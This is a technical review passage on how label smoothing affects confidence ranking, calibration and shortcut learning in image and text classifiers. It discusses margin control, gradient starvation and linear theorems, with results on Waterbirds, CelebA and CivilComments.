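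The damage seems concentrated among the most confident predictions. When Zhu and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of the ResNet's correct predictions, it also accepted about 45% of the wrong ones, with or without smoothing. But smoothing raised the average risk over all levels of coverage from about 1.0% to 2.5%, so the extra errors must have appeared at stricter thresholds.

Xia and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet, plus a network that labels each pixel of a street scene, and changed only the smoothing strength between runs. Smoothing slightly lowered risk when the models accepted nearly all predictions, but raised it when they accepted only the more confident ones. When risk on ImageNet was capped at 1%, the smoothed models could accept almost no predictions. In one street scene, both models mistook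 part of a pavement for road. The model trained without smoothing ranked this mistake among its uncertain predictions, while the smoothed model ranked it among its most confident.

These findings do not contradict the ideal case, in which smoothing preserves the ranking. That argument requires the model to fit all the data equally well. Xia and colleagues explain the damage by what happens when it doesn't. Compared with plain training, smoothing adds the following to the gradient of the highest logit:

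- ε(1 − 1/K) if the prediction is right, which pushes the logit down
- −ε/K if the prediction is wrong, which pushes it slightly up.

On ImageNet with ε = 0.1, these values are 0.0999 and −0.0001, so smoothing suppresses the top logit when the prediction is right but barely affects it when the prediction is wrong. With two classes, the values are 0.05 and −0.05. A smoothed model can be less confident about every image and still rank its mistakes too high by confidence. In these papers, "overconfidence" means this ranking error.

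This explanation is probably incomplete. Networks trained on CIFAR often fit their whole training set. By the end of training they make no wrong predictions on it, so the difference between right and wrong answers can matter only earlier in training. The tight clusters may explain more for these networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that lowering confidence on all examples erases information about which ones are hard, and a system needs that information to decide when to abstain.

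Temperature scaling did not improve the ranking in Zhu and colleagues' tests, even when they chose T on the test set. With two classes it can't change the ranking, because it divides every margin by the same number. The follow-up paper, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports that many popular calibration methods, both during and after training, make errors harder to detect. But Zhu and colleagues improved both calibration and ranking by combining two training methods that favor solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Their ResNet's AUROC rose to 93.8% and its ECE fell from 4.1% to 0.5%.

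Xia and colleagues' method for improving the confidence scores of smoothed ImageNet models fails on two-class benchmarks such as Waterbirds and CelebA. It centres each image's logits around zero, divides them by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score. On ImageNet, this recovers most of the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones that smoothing had removed, because wrong answers tend to have larger logits than right answers of the same confidence. With two classes, the centred logits are always m/2 and −m/2, where m is the margin. Dividing by their size removes m, so every image gets the same score and the method cannot rank them.

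There is less evidence on two-class problems. Xia and colleagues tested film reviews and two sets of customer records, and again found that smoothing worsened selective classification. But they used ε = 0.6, six times the usual 0.1, and the effect on the customer records was weaker and noisy. It is therefore uncertain how much smoothing at ε = 0.1 harms ranking when there are two classes.

### Misclassified examples and MaxSup

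Zhou and colleagues trace the confident mistakes to the part of the smoothing penalty that acts on misclassified examples, and they change the penalty to remove it. Their method, MaxSup, penalises the lead of the highest logit instead of the labelled class's logit:

ε × (highest logit − mean of all logits).

When the prediction is right, the two penalties are identical. When it is wrong, MaxSup pushes down the wrong class that the model currently prefers. With two classes and ε = 0.1, a gull that the classifier takes for a landbird with a margin of −2 gets these pushes towards the correct answer:

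| Training | Push per unit of margin |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.881 |
| Label smoothing | 0.831 |
| MaxSup | 0.931 |

MaxSup had higher average accuracy than label smoothing on ImageNet, with 77.7% against 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.5% against 76.1% for DeiT-Small. Its frozen features also gave 81.0% accuracy in the CIFAR-10 transfer test, close to plain training's 81.4%. These results don't directly show that MaxSup makes the model less confident in its mistakes.

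Zhou and colleagues also compared DeiT-Small models using Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. In their examples, the label-smoothed model often focused on irrelevant objects, such as a pole near a bird, while the MaxSup model focused more on the animal. This would matter a great deal for shortcut learning if it held in general, but a handful of pictures can't establish that. A heat map also doesn't show whether the prediction would change on a different background.

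Their results on unbalanced data raise more concern about label smoothing. They trained a ResNet-32 on versions of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 50 or 100 times as many images as the rarest. The baseline was focal loss, a form of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well.

| Imbalance | Training | All classes | Common classes | Less common classes |
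|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | Focal loss | 76.8% | 75.3% | 90.4% |
| 50 to 1 | With label smoothing | 80.5% | 81.1% | 75.4% |
| 50 to 1 | With MaxSup | 81.4% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| 100 to 1 | Focal loss | 74.7% | 71.6% | 87.2% |
| 100 to 1 | With label smoothing | 76.4% | 80.8% | 59.0% |
| 100 to 1 | With MaxSup | 76.4% | 79.9% | 62.4% |

Smoothing raised average accuracy, but accuracy on the less common classes fell by 15 points in one case and 28 in the other. MaxSup did not prevent this. The baseline is odd, however, because it did better on the less common classes than on the common ones. Judging by the averages, only one class counts as less common at an imbalance of 50 to 1, and two at 100 to 1. Shen and colleagues also list data with many rare classes among the cases where smoothing loses its effectiveness. But a minority group differs from a rare class, because its label may be common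 while the shortcut leads to the wrong label.

### Confidence within groups

Lowering the confidence of a shortcut-driven error from 0.999 to 0.95 does not correct the error. The margin moves from about −6.9 to −2.9, but the prediction changes only if the margin rises above zero.

The lower confidence slightly reduces the calibration error in a group where the classifier does badly. Suppose a classifier gets 60% of waterbirds on land right and 99% of landbirds on land. If its confidence is 0.999 on every image, it is overconfident by about 40 points in the first group and 1 point in the second. Lowering its confidence to 0.95 leaves it overconfident by 35 points in the first group and makes it underconfident by 4 points in the second. Neither a single smoothing strength nor a single temperature can correct both groups, because they need very different amounts of correction.

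Label smoothing can worsen average calibration while slightly improving calibration in a minority group. On data with the same mix of groups as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that used only the background could have an expected calibration error of zero. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 would raise it to 0.045. The classifier would misclassify every waterbird on land with or without smoothing, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy on that group would shrink from 0.984 to 0.936.

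Abstaining doesn't necessarily protect minority groups either. The same classifier is more confident about land scenes than water scenes, so a strict threshold would accept only the land scenes. That would cut its error rate from 5% to 1.6%, but it would label every bird it accepted a landbird. It can classify waterbirds correctly only when they are on water, and it would have rejected all of those scenes. Smoothing would not change this, because it leaves land scenes ranked above water scenes.

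In a real network smoothing can change the ranking, and an experiment by Xia and colleagues suggests that unfamiliar examples suffer most. They combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes, although the networks had trained only on photographs. Then they accepted the most confident 10% of the predictions. For ResNet-50 the results were:

| Smoothing strength ε | Photographs accepted | Error rate | Sketches accepted | Error rate |
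|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 1.2% | 1,148 | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 2.3% | 1,666 | 17.8% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 3.3% | 2,280 | 24.1% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 3.8% | 2,362 | 27.4% |

With smoothing at ε = 0.1, the system accepted 45% more sketches and made four times as many mistakes on them. The effect was milder for the vision transformer, whose error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.3% to 11.9%. Smoothing still lowered the error rate over the whole combined set.

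Sketches are only a rough stand-in for a minority group. The training data contained no sketches, whereas Waterbirds includes a few training images of waterbirds on land, which a network can memorise. A sketch also mostly removes colour and texture, while a bamboo forest behind a gull is evidence for the wrong label. A network could therefore be even more confident in mistakes caused by a shortcut than in its mistakes on sketches. Testing this would require measuring risk and coverage separately for each Waterbirds or CelebA group, with and without smoothing, which neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xia and colleagues did.

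## Why might limiting confidence reduce reliance on a shortcut?

Two theoretical arguments suggest that a classifier with limited margins should rely less on shortcuts. The first is that, during training, learning an easy feature can leave little gradient for learning harder ones. The second is that, if every example must have the same margin at the end of training, relying on a feature that raises the margin in one group and lowers it in another makes that harder to achieve. Researchers developed both arguments for other penalties, so applying them to label smoothing requires a further inference.

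### Gradient starvation

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, start from the fact that an example's cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the labelled class. The gradient scales with one minus that probability. Once any feature is enough to classify the example confidently, the gradient is close to zero, and the example contributes little to learning other features.

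The group sizes in Waterbirds show how large this effect could be. When all margins are zero, each of the 4,795 training images pushes with a strength of 0.5, for a total of about 2,400. Once the model has fitted the best background-only rule, the total is about 424. Half of that comes from the 240 minority images, which a large network can memorise. The 4,555 majority images supply only the other half, even though they contain most of the information about what gulls and woodpeckers look like.

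Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network and two crescent-shaped clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the clouds apart to leave a narrow gap, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to restore the curved boundary.

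In their formal definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained model's response to the second. They prove that this happens for two overlapping features of unequal strength, in a two-class problem with a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights. They also point out that starvation protects against overfitting if the dominant feature works on the test data too, because the model ignores the weaker ones.

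### Spectral decoupling

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit. With two classes and a single logit, this is the squared margin:

loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2) m².

In the linearised network, this penalty removes the terms that link the learning of one feature to another. The paper's more intuitive explanation is that spectral decoupling "encourages learning more features by penalizing confidence". A model can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning a new one. Increasing confidence in the existing feature also raises the margins of all the other examples with that feature, which increases the penalty.

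The first shortcut experiment used Colored MNIST, in which a network sorts handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digits are red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80% to 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. Test accuracy was 23.7% with plain training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% reached by a network trained on grey digits.

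Both networks scored 9.4% on test images with colour but no digit, so the one with spectral decoupling had also learned the colour shortcut. But the plain network was certain of its predictions, which had zero entropy, while the predictions of the network with spectral decoupling had an entropy of 0.41. In that network, a digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when a digit was present. This is the clearest experimental case of lower confidence accompanying better accuracy on examples that contradict a shortcut. However, the team chose every method's settings using the test data, and they warn that the result shows only that some control over features is possible.

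On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Two things make the gain less impressive. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from plain training with careful tuning, so much of the gap may reflect a weak baseline. The team also changed the penalty to

(λ/2) (logit − γ)²,

with separate values of λ and γ for each class, giving four settings to tune for worst-group accuracy. The chosen targets γ were 0.44 for portraits without blond hair and 2.5 for blond ones. In the paper's formula a positive logit favours the second class, so both targets pull towards "blond". Some of the gain could therefore come from a general shift towards that answer, which would help blond men even if the model relied on gender as much as before.

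### Why plain training prefers a shortcut plus noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, give a different explanation, based on a linear task in which the core feature is perfect. Each example consists of 300 numbers:

- the core feature, which always equals the label (+1 or −1)
- the shortcut, which matches the label in 90% of training examples and is multiplied by 10
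- 298 numbers of random noise.

There are 1,000 training examples. In the test data the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time.

A linear classifier could classify every example correctly using the core feature alone. With plain training, it reached 100% accuracy on the training data but stayed below 40% on the test data, even after 50,000 passes. Test accuracy was about 90% on majority examples and 30% on minority ones. The core feature has no noise and the model has fewer weights than training examples, unlike in the memorisation argument of Sagawa and colleagues.

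The cause is again that plain training tends toward the smallest weights that give every example a set margin, here 1. Using the core feature alone takes a weight of 1, which has a squared size of 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so the majority examples need a weight of just 0.1, which has a squared size of 0.01. This gives each minority example a margin of −1, which the noise weights must raise by 2. If the noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, this adds roughly 4k/d to the squared size, where k is the number of minority examples and d is the number of noise dimensions. With ten noise dimensions for every minority example, the total is 0.41, so combining the shortcut with noise takes smaller weights than using the core feature.

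The experiment has only about three noise dimensions per minority example, which by this estimate is too few for a pure shortcut rule to be the best classifier. The best classifier then combines the shortcut with the core feature, but the trained one still relied more on the shortcut. The memorised noise does not help on a new minority example, where the shortcut's contribution outweighs the core feature's, so accuracy falls below 50%.

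Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the minority is small, the shortcut is large and there is enough noise. With 1,000 training examples, the proof requires about 45 million noise dimensions per minority example, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment. The experiment is separate evidence for the same pattern.

Weight decay did not solve the problem. In a version with 800 dimensions, a very weak penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties lowered it below the level reached with no penalty. Puli and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on the weights favours the shortcut because the shortcut achieves more per unit of weight.

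### Why equal margins require the core feature

Now suppose every training example must have the same margin b. The shortcut raises the margin of majority examples and lowers the margin of minority examples by the same amount. The model would have to cancel this difference exactly on all 1,000 examples by adjusting only 298 noise weights, which is impossible when the noise is random. The shortcut and noise weights must therefore all be zero, and the core feature must have weight b. Puli and colleagues prove that this holds whenever there are fewer dimensions than examples.

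They use the name margin control for losses that fall as the margin grows up to a set value and rise beyond it. Such a loss is lowest when all margins equal that value. They tested four:

- spectral decoupling
- a "log penalty", which adds a multiple of ln(1 + m²) to cross-entropy
- a "stitched" loss, which follows cross-entropy up to the chosen margin and then its mirror image
- a "damped" loss, which multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.

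On the linear task, spectral decoupling, the log penalty and the stitched loss reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes, and the damped loss came close. A second experiment used a network with one hidden layer of 200 units, trained on 3,000 examples with 100 dimensions. Plain training stayed below 40% test accuracy, while margin control reached 100%. Because this network has about 20,000 weights, the theorem no longer applies to it, but equal margins can still help.

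Equal margins also offer a different explanation for why spectral decoupling works. The starvation theory assumes that training examples are nearly perpendicular. In the linear task, two examples with the same label and shortcut value are far from perpendicular, because the shortcut alone adds 100 to their inner product, but spectral decoupling still works. Puli and colleagues conclude that equal margins, rather than starvation theory, explain this result, at least for this task.

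### Margin control on Waterbirds, CelebA and online comments

The same team tested margin control on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. In CivilComments, the shortcut is the mention of particular demographic groups. The team compared margin control with two methods that first train an ordinary model and use it to infer which examples contradict the shortcut. Just Train Twice then trains a second model with extra weight on the first model's mistakes. Correct-n-Contrast trains the second model to represent examples of the same class similarly across the inferred groups.

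The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs. The first number in each cell comes from tuning on validation data with group labels, and the second from tuning without them.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.8% / 69.1% | 72.8% / 57.5% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% / 78.7% | 81.4% / 70.3% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% / 77.9% | 82.8% / 74.2% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
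| Damped loss | 78.6% / 74.8% | 79.4% / 70.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| Stitched loss | 75.9% / 74.5% | 81.1% / 76.7% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.7% / 71.7% | 75.2% / 53.3% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 68.0% / 60.0% | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.8% / 61.4% |

All four losses beat plain training on all three datasets, with or without group labels for tuning. This is most useful when group labels aren't available, because a developer who doesn't know about a shortcut can't label the groups.

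Other work makes the Waterbirds gain less convincing. Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with plain training on the same kind of network, five points above the best margin-control result. They searched 50 combinations of settings, while Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Some of the averages are also unstable because they come from only two runs. For example, the plain CelebA score has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

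Puli and colleagues suggest that good tuning helps plain training so much because it acts as a crude form of margin control. On CelebA, plain training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of their eight hyperparameter combinations, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. In the best plain run, a high learning rate and strong weight decay seem to have kept margins from growing. The team stopped that run early, when the losses of majority and minority examples were both about 0.4. The loss curves fit this explanation, but they come from two runs that differ in both learning rate and weight decay, so they can't establish the cause.

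### Two-class label smoothing as margin control

With two classes, label smoothing fits the description of margin control, because its loss falls as the margin grows to the ideal value (2.94 for ε = 0.1) and rises if the margin grows further.

On the linear task, the smoothed loss is lowest only if all margins are 2.94. By the equal-margin theorem, only one classifier achieves this, and it gives the core feature a weight of 2.94 and sets everything else to zero. The loss is convex for a linear model, so gradient descent with a suitable step size would eventually reach that classifier. Label smoothing should therefore give 100% test accuracy on this task if training lasts long enough.

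This is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Puli and colleagues don't mention label smoothing or test it on the linear task or the benchmarks, and *Gradient Starvation* doesn't test it either.

The starvation argument supports label smoothing less. When a model trained on Waterbirds has learned the best rule that uses only the background, smoothing multiplies each image's gradient towards the correct class by 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the total falls from 424 to about 381, so the model has slightly less gradient for learning the bird than in plain training. If label smoothing helps, it more likely does so by equalising margins late in training than by restoring a starved gradient.

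Margin-control losses also differ in how strongly they change the margin. The table gives the slopes of four losses, each set to have its minimum at a margin of 2.94. A negative slope means training raises the margin.

| Margin | Label smoothing (ε = 0.1) | Spectral decoupling (λ = 0.017) | Log penalty | Stitched loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.932 | −1.050 | −1.021 | −0.982 |
| −2 | −0.831 | −0.915 | −0.946 | −0.881 |
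| 0 | −0.450 | −0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 2 | −0.069 | −0.085 | −0.054 | −0.119 |
| 4 | +0.032 | +0.050 | +0.021 | +0.131 |
| 8 | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.020 | +0.892 |

At a margin of 8, label smoothing pulls back less than half as hard as spectral decoupling and about one eighteenth as hard as the stitched loss. But a weak pull may be enough, because the log penalty pulls even less hard at that margin and performed well on the benchmarks. The bigger difference may be that spectral decoupling and the log penalty correct misclassified examples more strongly, while label smoothing corrects them more weakly. For example, a waterbird on land with a margin of −2 gets a push of 0.915 from spectral decoupling and 0.831 from label smoothing.

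The benchmark versions of margin control also used separate settings for each class, while ordinary label smoothing uses one strength for both. About three quarters of Waterbirds training images show landbirds, and Puli and colleagues tuned the settings separately because they worried that a single limit would lead the model to fit the common class and overfit the rest.

The usual label smoothing strength, ε = 0.1, may also be too low. The best plain CelebA run had an average loss of 0.4, which a margin of about 0.7 on every image would produce. Label smoothing would need an ε of about 0.66 to make that margin the ideal one.

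Experiments on adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to flip the prediction, also suggest caution about treating these penalties as interchangeable. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) compares label smoothing with logit squeezing, a related penalty on the logits, as defences against these attacks. With random noise added to the training images, both methods made the logits less sensitive to changes in the image. But label smoothing also aligned the gradients of different logits more closely, while logit squeezing increased the gap between the logits. Good results for spectral decoupling therefore do not guarantee good results for label smoothing.

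### Equal margins through memorisation

The equal-margin theorem holds only when there are fewer dimensions than examples. Image networks have far more weights than training images, which gives them many ways to equalise margins. A network could use the water in the background to reach a margin of 2.94 on most gulls, then memorise each gull in a forest until its margin is also 2.94. The smoothed training loss would then be at its minimum, but the network would still misclassify a new gull in a forest.

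Suppose the linear task had 10,000 noise dimensions instead of 298, with the same 1,000 examples and 100 of them in the minority. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the smoothed loss would converge to the smallest weights that put every training margin at 2.94. By calculation, the shortcut would supply about 70% of that margin on a majority example, the core feature about 4%, and memorised noise the rest. The classifier would get nearly every new minority example wrong, even though its training margins were all equal.

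Puli and colleagues acknowledge that in large models more than one solution can have equal margins, so equal margins alone don't determine which solution training finds. All their benchmark networks are large in this sense, and margin control still beat plain training on each dataset. They take this as a sign that combining equal margins with weight decay selects better solutions in practice. The calculation above shows that small weights alone don't guarantee a better solution. Real networks may do better because pretraining has already made the core feature easy to use.

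The theory also assumes that the core feature predicts the label perfectly, but some of CelebA's hair-colour labels are wrong. When Puli and colleagues trained with the damped loss on equal numbers from every group, which removes the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was still only 89%. Many of the errors were portraits with doubtful labels. To reach equal margins on wrongly labelled images, a model has to memorise them, whatever feature it uses.

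### Evidence that shortcuts persist under margin control

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. They study linear networks on clustered data, where most clusters are large and have a shortcut that agrees with the label. The network learns features associated with large clusters faster. Those features also keep more influence after training with squared error, which penalises the squared distance between the output and a target of +1 or −1.

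If the cluster centres are perpendicular and all at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on the direction of cluster k is

π_k / (v + π_k),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. With no variance, every cluster gets a weight of 1, whatever its size. With a variance of 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. So it is the spread within clusters that lets the large ones dominate.

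Squared error already penalises margins that are too large, so on this account limiting margins is not enough. Lim and colleagues also prove that a linear classifier trained with very strong spectral decoupling ends up with the same decision boundary as one trained with squared error. A strong penalty keeps margins near zero, where cross-entropy is almost a straight line with a slope of −1/2. Adding (λ/2)m² to that line gives, apart from a constant,

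(λ/2) (m − 1/(2λ))²,

which is squared error with a smaller target.

The same reasoning applies to label smoothing when ε is close to 1. Its loss near a margin of zero is approximately a constant plus

(1/8) (m − 2(1 − ε))²,

again a squared error. Very strong smoothing would therefore have the same weakness. Lim and colleagues don't discuss label smoothing, and this approximation is much less accurate for the margins that matter at ε = 0.1.

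These results are consistent with those of Puli and colleagues. In the linear task with a perfect core feature, squared error also selects that feature alone, because using it makes the error zero. This result depends on whether the core feature can give every example the same margin. If gulls vary so much that no bird feature does this, the model can't reach equal margins without memorisation. The loss then favours whichever features most reduce the spread of margins across the whole training set, and these may include the background.

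Lim and colleagues also trained a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling. They constructed a "shortcut label" for each dataset by inspecting what the network predicted for most of each group. On Waterbirds, it counts a bird as a waterbird only if it is a waterbird on water. On CelebA, it counts a person as blond only if she is a blond woman. They then measured how often test predictions matched each label:

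| Dataset | Match with shortcut label | Match with true label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 83% | about 82% |
| CelebA | about 95.3% | about 95.1% |

These figures were roughly the same for all three losses. The differences are small, but the two labels disagree only about waterbirds on land and blond men, who make up 11% and 0.9% of the test images. Allowing for rounding, the figures imply an accuracy of 41% to 50% on waterbirds on land and 33% to 44% on blond men, so the network trained with spectral decoupling was wrong about at least half of each group. Lim and colleagues also report accuracies of 47.2% for waterbirds on land and 40.4% for blond men, averaged over five runs, but they don't say which loss they used.

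Lim and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which puts the ideal margin at about 1.6, compared with 2.94 for label smoothing with ε = 0.1, so their limit on margins wasn't too loose. But they used one fixed penalty, whereas Puli and colleagues used class-specific targets and tuning to reach the 80.5% and 81.4% they report for spectral decoupling. The networks and optimisers also differed. The contrast suggests that limiting margins without tuning for minority groups may do little to help them. Label smoothing at its standard strength is usually applied without such tuning.

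## When does label smoothing favour the shortcut?

Label smoothing favours the shortcut when the shortcut varies less within each class than the core feature does. The equal-margin argument, which Puli and colleagues developed for related losses, requires a core feature that can give every training example the same margin. If only the shortcut can do that, the same reasoning implies that label smoothing favours the shortcut instead. Chidambaram and Ge (2025) prove this for linear classifiers in *For Better or for Worse?* and demonstrate it on small image tasks.

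Suppose someone photographed every waterbird in front of the same patch of sea and every landbird in front of the same clump of bamboo, so that within each class only the birds varied, in species, pose and size. With ε = 0.1, smoothing sets an ideal margin of 2.94 for every picture. A classifier can reach that margin exactly by using the background alone, but if it used the bird at all, its margins would differ from picture to picture.

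### Low-variance and high-variance features

In Chidambaram and Ge's model, an example is a list of numbers with a label of +1 or −1. They divide the list into a low-variance feature, which they suggest thinking of as a fixed background, and a high-variance feature, the object in front of it. They multiply each number by the label before measuring variance, so that both classes point in the same direction. The variance then describes how consistent a feature is, rather than how large it is.

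Their simplest example has two numbers. The first lies anywhere between 1 and 10 times the label, and the second is always 0.1 times the label. Either number alone separates the classes perfectly. By calculation, plain training and label smoothing with ε = 0.1 favour very different weights:

| Training | Weight on the varying number | Weight on the constant number | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (up to scale) | 0.99 | 0.099 | 1 to 9.9 |
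| Label smoothing | 0 | 29.4 | 2.94 for every example |

Plain training favours the varying number because it is larger and so needs less weight to reach a fixed margin, here 1. Label smoothing instead favours the constant number, even though this takes a weight of 29.4, because only that number can put every example at the ideal margin.

Chidambaram and Ge trained logistic regression, a linear classifier that uses cross-entropy, on 500 points of this kind. With smoothing, the decision boundary came close to the one that uses only the constant number, and stronger smoothing brought it closer. With weight decay, the boundary stayed much further away. None of the smoothed boundaries matched the theory exactly, which they attributed to the limited data and training time.

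### Why weight decay can favour the core feature

The theorem on weight decay makes one strong assumption. For every direction of length 1 within the low-variance feature, there must be a direction of length 1 within the high-variance feature that gives a larger margin on every example. Under that assumption, cross-entropy with weight decay of any strength has a single best weight vector w, and at least half of its squared size lies on the high-variance feature:

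‖w_high‖² ≥ ½ ‖w‖².

The proof shows that any classifier that breaks this rule can be improved. Suppose the low-variance part has a weight of 0.8 and the high-variance part 0.6. Changing both weights to 0.707 keeps the sum of their squares at 1, so the weight-decay penalty stays the same. The low-variance part loses 0.093 and the high-variance part gains 0.107. Each unit of weight also adds more to the margin on the high-variance part than on the low-variance part, so all the margins grow and the loss falls.

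The same bound holds for the maximum-margin classifier, which plain training approaches on separable data, so plain training would also use the core feature in this setting.

The assumption must hold on every example, which is hard to satisfy with real photographs. It fails if a single distant gull gives a smaller margin than the sea behind it. The guarantee is also modest, because a classifier with half of its squared weight on the bird may still rely on the background.

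### Why smoothing favours the consistent feature

The theorem on label smoothing needs weaker assumptions. The product of the low-variance feature and the label must have a nonzero average, so that the feature carries some information about the class. The high-variance feature must vary by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Either feature may separate the classes better. Under these assumptions, for any smoothing strength between 0 and 1, the best classifier's weight on the high-variance feature shrinks to zero as the variance of the low-variance feature shrinks to zero.

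Chidambaram and Ge state that this weight is at most a constant times the low-variance feature's variance. Their printed proof bounds the square of the weight instead, which gives a slower rate but the same limit.

The proof relies on the convexity of the smoothed loss, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to margins, it means that examples with different margins have a higher average loss than examples that all share the average margin. For instance, with ε = 0.1:

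- if half the examples have a margin of 2 and half have a margin of 4, the average loss is 0.223
- if all of them have a margin of 3, the loss is 0.199.

The classifier is right about every example in both cases, so the extra 0.024 is purely a cost of variation.

The argument then has three steps:

1. The loss can't fall below its value at the ideal margin, which is 0.199 for ε = 0.1.
2. A classifier that uses only the low-variance feature can set its average margin to the ideal value. Its loss exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the variance of its margins, which is small.
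3. A classifier with a substantial weight on the high-variance feature has margins that vary, and its loss exceeds the minimum by at least another constant times that variation.

Once the low-variance feature is consistent enough, the second classifier costs more than the first, however well the high-variance feature predicts the label.

Label smoothing adds a penalty to cross-entropy that is linear in the margin, so it doesn't change the curvature of the loss. With or without smoothing, margins of 2 and 4 give an average loss 0.024 higher than two margins of 3. Plain training can avoid this extra loss by making all the margins larger, because the curvature falls from 0.047 at a margin of 2.94 to only 0.0003 at a margin of 8, where variation adds almost no loss. Smoothing keeps the margins in the range where variation adds much more.

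Chidambaram and Ge prove the same result for mixup with any symmetric distribution of blending proportions, as long as it sometimes blends examples. Their proof is harder because the ideal output changes with the proportions, but it uses the same comparison between average loss and loss at the average.

### A penalty on varied outputs

For networks, Chidambaram and Ge prove a weaker result that applies to any classifier and any number of classes:

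smoothed loss ≥ lowest possible loss + C × (the sum over classes y of the share of examples in class y × the variance of the output probabilities within class y),

where C is a positive constant. The formula follows the May 2024 version of the paper. The published version puts an average inside the variance, which would make each term zero if read literally.

By calculation, C can be about 1.2 for two classes and ε = 0.1, if the variance is that of the correct class's probability. If this probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, waterbirds and landbirds, the loss must be at least 0.012 above its minimum. Training therefore has to produce nearly identical outputs for all pictures of the same class to get close to the minimum. Müller and colleagues observed something similar in the tight clusters formed by networks trained with label smoothing.

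This bound doesn't show that a network will use the shortcut. A network with enough layers could use only the bird and still have low output variance, by giving the same output for very different pictures of gulls. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that the bound doesn't describe the network that training produces.

The bound also does not separate smoothing from plain training, because the same reasoning gives a similar bound for plain cross-entropy. The two differ in how much the margins can vary while the probabilities stay nearly equal. Margins of 8 and 12 both give probabilities above 0.999, so a plainly trained network can have almost constant outputs and widely varying margins. A smoothed network with probabilities near 0.95 can have nearly equal outputs only if its margins are nearly equal.

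### One faint pixel that reveals the label

The first image experiment used two classes of CIFAR-10, aeroplanes and cars, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. After standardising the images, Chidambaram and Ge replaced the red value of the top-left pixel in every training image with 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. They left the test images unchanged. A second version used apples and aquarium fish from CIFAR-100, with 1,000 training images and 200 test images.

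They trained logistic regression with 20 evenly spaced settings of each regulariser and averaged five runs per setting:

- label smoothing from 0 to 0.75
- mixup from none to a strength of 8, where most blends are close to half and half
- weight decay from 0 to 0.1.

Test error was high at every setting of label smoothing and mixup, but much lower at every weight-decay setting above zero. Relative to their other weights, the classifiers trained with label smoothing or mixup also put a far larger weight on the pixel than those trained with weight decay did.

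Plain training, where smoothing is set to zero, also failed, so smoothing didn't help on this task but did no new harm. The bound in the theorem about weight decay also covers the maximum-margin classifier, but the theorem's assumption probably doesn't hold here, so it doesn't predict that plain training would succeed. A linear classifier can't easily tell every aeroplane from every car by their ordinary pixels, and on the images it gets wrong, the altered pixel gives the larger margin.

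The test result also depends on the pixel's scale, not only on how much the model used the shortcut during training. In the test images, the pixel has its natural value, typically about ±1, which is ten times larger than in training, so any weight on it has ten times the effect. Training took about 2,000 steps with Adam, an optimiser that changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, here 0.005, in each step. The pixel's weight could therefore reach about 10, which would add only 1 to the margin of a training image but could shift the score of a test image by 10 in either direction.

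Chidambaram and Ge report the same pattern for pixel values as small as 0.00001. At that size the pixel could add only about 0.0001 to a training margin, so it gave the classifier almost no help on the training set. The high test error must have come mainly from a large weight multiplying a pixel of normal brightness. The pixel task is therefore weaker evidence for the theorem than it first appears.

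A cleaner check used synthetic data with ten numbers per example. Five were always 0.1 times the label, and the other five varied between 1 and 100 times the label. Weight decay always left substantial weight on the varying numbers, but even slight smoothing reduced that weight to almost zero. Here smoothing caused the change, because the classifier trained without it had used the varying numbers.

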